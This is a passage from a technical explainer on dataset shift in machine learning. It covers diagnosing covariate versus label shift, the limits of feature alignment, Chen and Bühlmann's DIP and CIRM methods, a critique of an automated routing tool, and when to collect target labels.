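| Concept shift, without such an effect | labels | adjust the model or retrain | the form of the change, if adjusting | none without labels |
| Measurement change | inputs, or readings of the same cases on both devices | calibrate | the form of the change | devices still disagree about the same case |
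| Selection bias | inclusion probabilities, or population data on what drives inclusion | weight by inverse inclusion probability, or recombine groups | every relevant kind of case could enter the dataset | huge weights or missing groups |
| Changed spurious correlation | none, if the source records the attribute | penalize the dependence that the graph rules out | the relation between attribute and label | predictions change when someone edits the attribute |
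| Unstable features, target unknown | none | stable features or graph surgery | the graph | large errors in a held-out source |
| Shift caused by the learner's actions | expert's answers in states the learner reaches | DAgger | the expert sees what the learner sees | errors grow during a run |

The data in the second column can be hard to get. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) points out that adaptation methods typically require observations of the variables behind a shift in the target, which it considers unrealistic. Some methods are also hard to carry out. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) notes that graph surgery may require estimating causal effects, and that many causal methods don't scale well.

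### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The signs of failure in the last column don't always appear. Suppose X causes Y, with P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2, and the share of cases with X = 1 falls from 50% to 30%. This is covariate shift, so the right prediction at X = 1 is still 0.8.

An analyst who assumes label shift starts from P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2, which are both correct in the source. To find the new frequency π of Y = 1, the analyst solves

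0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.3

which gives π = 1/6, or about 0.17. The prior odds fall from 1 to 0.2, so the odds at X = 1 fall from 4 to 0.8, and the predicted probability becomes 0.44.

| In the target | Truth | Assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 38% |

The "corrected" classifier never predicts Y = 1, so it misclassifies every case where Y = 1. Leaving the model alone would have kept the error rate at 20%. The opposite mistake is to leave the model alone when the shift is a label shift. The probabilities are then wrong by the same amounts, but the classifier's error rate is 20%, compared with a best possible rate of 17%.

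The unlabelled data don't reveal the error here, because π = 1/6 reproduces the 30% exactly. Under label shift, the share of cases with X = 1 has to stay between 20% and 80%. If it had fallen to 10%, the same equation would have given π = −1/6, which is impossible. Even this sign of error would be missing with the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues, because its estimates can't become negative and would approach zero instead.

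A few target labels can usually distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Among 20 target cases with X = 1, we expect 16 with Y = 1 under covariate shift and 9 under label shift. If we choose covariate shift when at least 13 have Y = 1, and otherwise label shift, we are right about 97% of the time under covariate shift and 95% of the time under label shift.

### Why aligning features can do harm

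Many neural networks for adaptation skip the diagnosis. They learn features that have the same distribution in source and target, and train a classifier on those features with the source labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on this approach for two classes when the inputs determine the label:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)²

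Here d_Y measures how much the class frequencies differ between the domains, and d_Z how much the features differ. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds if d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Perfect alignment makes d_Z zero, so if one class falls from 50% of cases to 10%, d_Y² is about 0.15 and the two error rates add up to at least 7%.

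Counting predictions directly gives a stronger limit for these numbers. A classifier based on perfectly aligned features predicts the class equally often in both domains. Because the class's actual rate is 50% in one domain and 10% in the other, the classifier's two error rates must add up to at least 40%. This limit holds even if the inputs don't determine the label. For the disease test, where the disease rate changed by the same amount, the two error rates added up to only 34% without any alignment.

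If the two domains have equal class frequencies, the bound is zero, but alignment can still fail. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. Assigning class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ classifies both domains perfectly. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them exactly, but then every value has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%.

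They also trained an alignment network on three collections of digit images, two of handwritten digits and one of photographed house numbers. Accuracy on the target rose in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The digit frequencies differ between the collections, which fits the theory, and the same pattern appeared in artificially unbalanced data. Stopping training at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires labels for the target data.

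Even under covariate shift, alignment can be too strict. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where ordinary training on the source does better than alignment, particularly if the domains partly overlap. In the example of the hospitals with three age groups, only one hospital treats the oldest patients, so a feature with the same distribution in both can't be the age group itself. Alignment would therefore hide some information about age, even though the risk at each age is the same in both hospitals.

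### Conditions for successful alignment

In *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, Chen and Bühlmann (2021) work out when alignment helps in linear models where a shift adds a constant to some of the variables. The simplest method they study, domain invariant projection (DIP), fits a regression to the source data while keeping the average prediction the same for source and target inputs. They compare it with ordinary regression on the source data in three small examples. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the target data.

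| Example | Source regression | DIP | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, X shifts | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |
| Y causes X, X shifts | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Y causes X, both shift | 0.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |

In the first example, the shift in X lowers the average label by 4. DIP keeps the average prediction the same, which adds 4² = 16 to the squared error. In the third example, the average label moves by 2, and DIP's error rises by 4 for the same reason. DIP succeeds in the second example because the label's distribution has not changed, so the average prediction should not change either.

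For this successful case, they derive the exact cost of alignment. If the features' noise terms are independent and have equal variance, the errors are:

best linear prediction: σ² / (1 + ρ|b|²)
DIP: σ² / (1 + ρ|b|² − ρ(u·b)²)

Here σ² is the variance of the label, ρ is that variance divided by the variance of the features' noise, b lists the label's effects on the features, and u is the direction of the shift, scaled to length 1. DIP discards the information along u. In the second example, σ² = 0.2, ρ = 2, |b|² = 2 and (u·b)² = 4/3, which gives errors of 0.04 and 0.086. If a shift moves the features in exactly the same direction as the label does, DIP can do no better than predict the average label every time. The error of source regression grows with the square of the shift's size, while DIP's error doesn't depend on the size.

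When these conditions hold, DIP has the same error in the source as in the target, so its source error can be used to choose between several sources. However, the source error doesn't show when the conditions fail. In the first example it is 0.33, which looks harmless.

To handle a shift in the label, Chen and Bühlmann propose conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), which needs at least two labelled sources. CIRM first finds a combination of features whose average given the label is the same in all sources. It uses this combination as a stand-in for the label, subtracts its contribution from the features, and aligns what remains. If a label shift adds 4 to DIP's error, it adds 4 divided by the square of DIP's denominator in the formula above to CIRM's error, which is 0.16 if that denominator is 5. The guarantee requires that Y causes X, that at least one combination of features stays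 stable given the label, and that the shift in the target's features is a combination of shifts already seen between the sources.

They tested these conditions in simulations, most of them with 5,000 cases per environment and 100 randomly generated models per comparison:

| Simulated situation | Method | Beats source regression |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X, label unchanged | DIP | at least 97 of 100 |
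| X causes Y | DIP | 0 of 100 |
| Y causes X, label shifts, no stable combination | CIRM | 64 of 100 |
| Causes and effects mixed, label shifts | CIRM | 64 of 100 |
| The same, with the causes known | adapted CIRM | 96 of 100 |

CIRM also did better in about 95% of cases when its assumptions held. When the shift changed the features' variance instead of their average, matching averages had no effect, but matching a fuller description of the distribution helped. The method therefore has to suit the form of the shift as well as its place in the graph. Chen and Bühlmann also tested adaptation on handwritten digits with artificial shifts and on a real dataset. They concluded from the real dataset that adaptation can be difficult when little is known about how the data arose.

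### Automatic routing from diagnosis to method

*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint, describes software meant to take a user from diagnosis to method automatically. It first grades the user's causal knowledge:

- Level A: a causal graph, which the software uses to look for changed mechanisms.
- Level B: several training environments, which it searches for features that predict the label stably.
- Level C: one dataset without a graph, for which it splits the fall in accuracy between P(X) and P(Y|X).
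- Level D: one dataset with many features, for which it uses only statistical methods.

The type of shift, the level and the computing budget then determine the method. If the type is uncertain, the software can fall back on weighted conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds only if reweighting makes the source and target distributions match. Weights based on inputs do this under covariate shift but not if P(Y|X) has changed, so the software still has to establish that P(Y|X) is unchanged before it can rely on the guarantee with these weights.

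In a test on simulated data, the software identified every concept shift but no covariate or mixed shifts, even when given the correct graph. Its statistical test detected a change in P(Y|X), and that result overrode the graph. The test may have been right, because the label causes the features in this simulation, and the supposed covariate shift changes how strongly the label affects one of them. That is a conditional shift, which does change P(Y|X), so the ground truth used to score the software seems to be wrong.

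The preprint's main measure of success is the gap between source and target accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training: target accuracy | Gap | CausalShift: target accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 71.5% | 26.7 points | 67.6% | 6.8 points |
| Coloured digits | 12.0% | 72.6 points | 50.0% | 0.1 points |
| Tumour images | 79.9% | 19.9 points | 80.5% | 19.5 points |
| US census tasks | 72.2% | 0.2 points | 72.2% | 0.2 points |

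A model can close this gap by getting worse on the source. On the simulated data, source accuracy fell from about 98% to 74%, and target accuracy fell as well. The coloured digits have two classes, so random guessing would achieve about 50% accuracy. That accuracy is better than the result of relying on a colour that now indicates the wrong class, but it doesn't show that the classifier learned to use shape. The 0.6-point gain on tumour images amounts to 6 of 1,000 test images. One passage of the preprint attributes most of the accuracy gap on these images to P(X), and another attributes most of it to P(Y|X).

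At Level D, the setting intended for users who know least about the causes, the software runs without its causal parts. Its gap on the simulated data was 30.5 points, worse than ordinary training. Automatic routing may still be useful as a checklist, but these tests give little reason to trust its choices.

### Choosing a method without the full graph

Practitioners rarely know the whole causal graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that practitioners choose which independence to impose without knowing which one the graph permits, and that even methods that adapt this choice to the problem take the graph as input. Causal features may also lack their assumed advantage in practice. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that predictors using all features were more accurate than those using only causal ones,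 both inside and outside the training domains, on all 16 tabular tasks they tried.

Choosing a method can require much less than the full causal graph. In the wrong-diagnosis example, it is enough to know that X causes Y and that only the cause can change. DIP's guarantee requires that Y causes the features and that only the features shift, but it allows hidden common causes among the features. If some features are causes of the label and others are effects, Chen and Bühlmann require only that we know which features are downstream of the label, and which are direct causes of the label or of those downstream features. They call this a rough causal structure. With it, we can subtract from the label and its effects the part we can predict from the causes, and treat what remains as an anticausal problem. Goddard and Xiang describe the general mixed problem, where we lack this knowledge, as still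 open.

A few target labels can make up for uncertainty about the graph. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* studies this for linear regression. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer for a population with a different range of skin tones. We know that the causes of the cancer are safe to use and that one symptom is not, but we are unsure about another symptom. We therefore train two models on the source data, one using only the causes and the other also using the uncertain symptom, and use the target labels to choose between them.

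The paper's procedure splits the target labels in half. With the first half, it trains a new model and discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from the new model's. If no candidates remain, it uses the new model, which protects against doing much worse than retraining. With the second half, it combines the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats these two steps.

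This works if every other candidate's squared error in the target exceeds the best candidate's by more than roughly

log(number of candidates) / number of target labels

up to a constant factor, provided there is plenty of source data and the inputs have not shifted too far. With 100 labels, this threshold is about 0.02 for eight candidates and 0.07 for 1,024, which is every subset of ten features. Vague causal knowledge that leaves many candidates can therefore still help. If the differences are smaller than the threshold, no method can reliably find the best candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

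### When to collect labels or retrain

If D points into the label and no recorded effect of the label is stable, we can't learn the new P(Y|X) from unlabelled data, so we need target labels. Target labels are also the better choice if two diagnoses of the shift fit the unlabelled data but lead to different predictions.

Retraining from scratch takes more labels than checking a diagnosis of the shift. In linear regression, the extra error from a limited sample is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of labels. Source data therefore adds little for a model with ten features and several thousand target labels, but a model with a thousand features and two hundred target labels depends on it. Adding older patients to the source data improved the intensive care model from the previous section more than retraining it on 250 target cases did.

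If labels are expensive, we should collect them where the candidate diagnoses' predictions differ most. In the wrong-diagnosis example, the predictions differ by 36 percentage points at X = 1 and by 15 at X = 0, so a label for a case with X = 1 is usually more informative.
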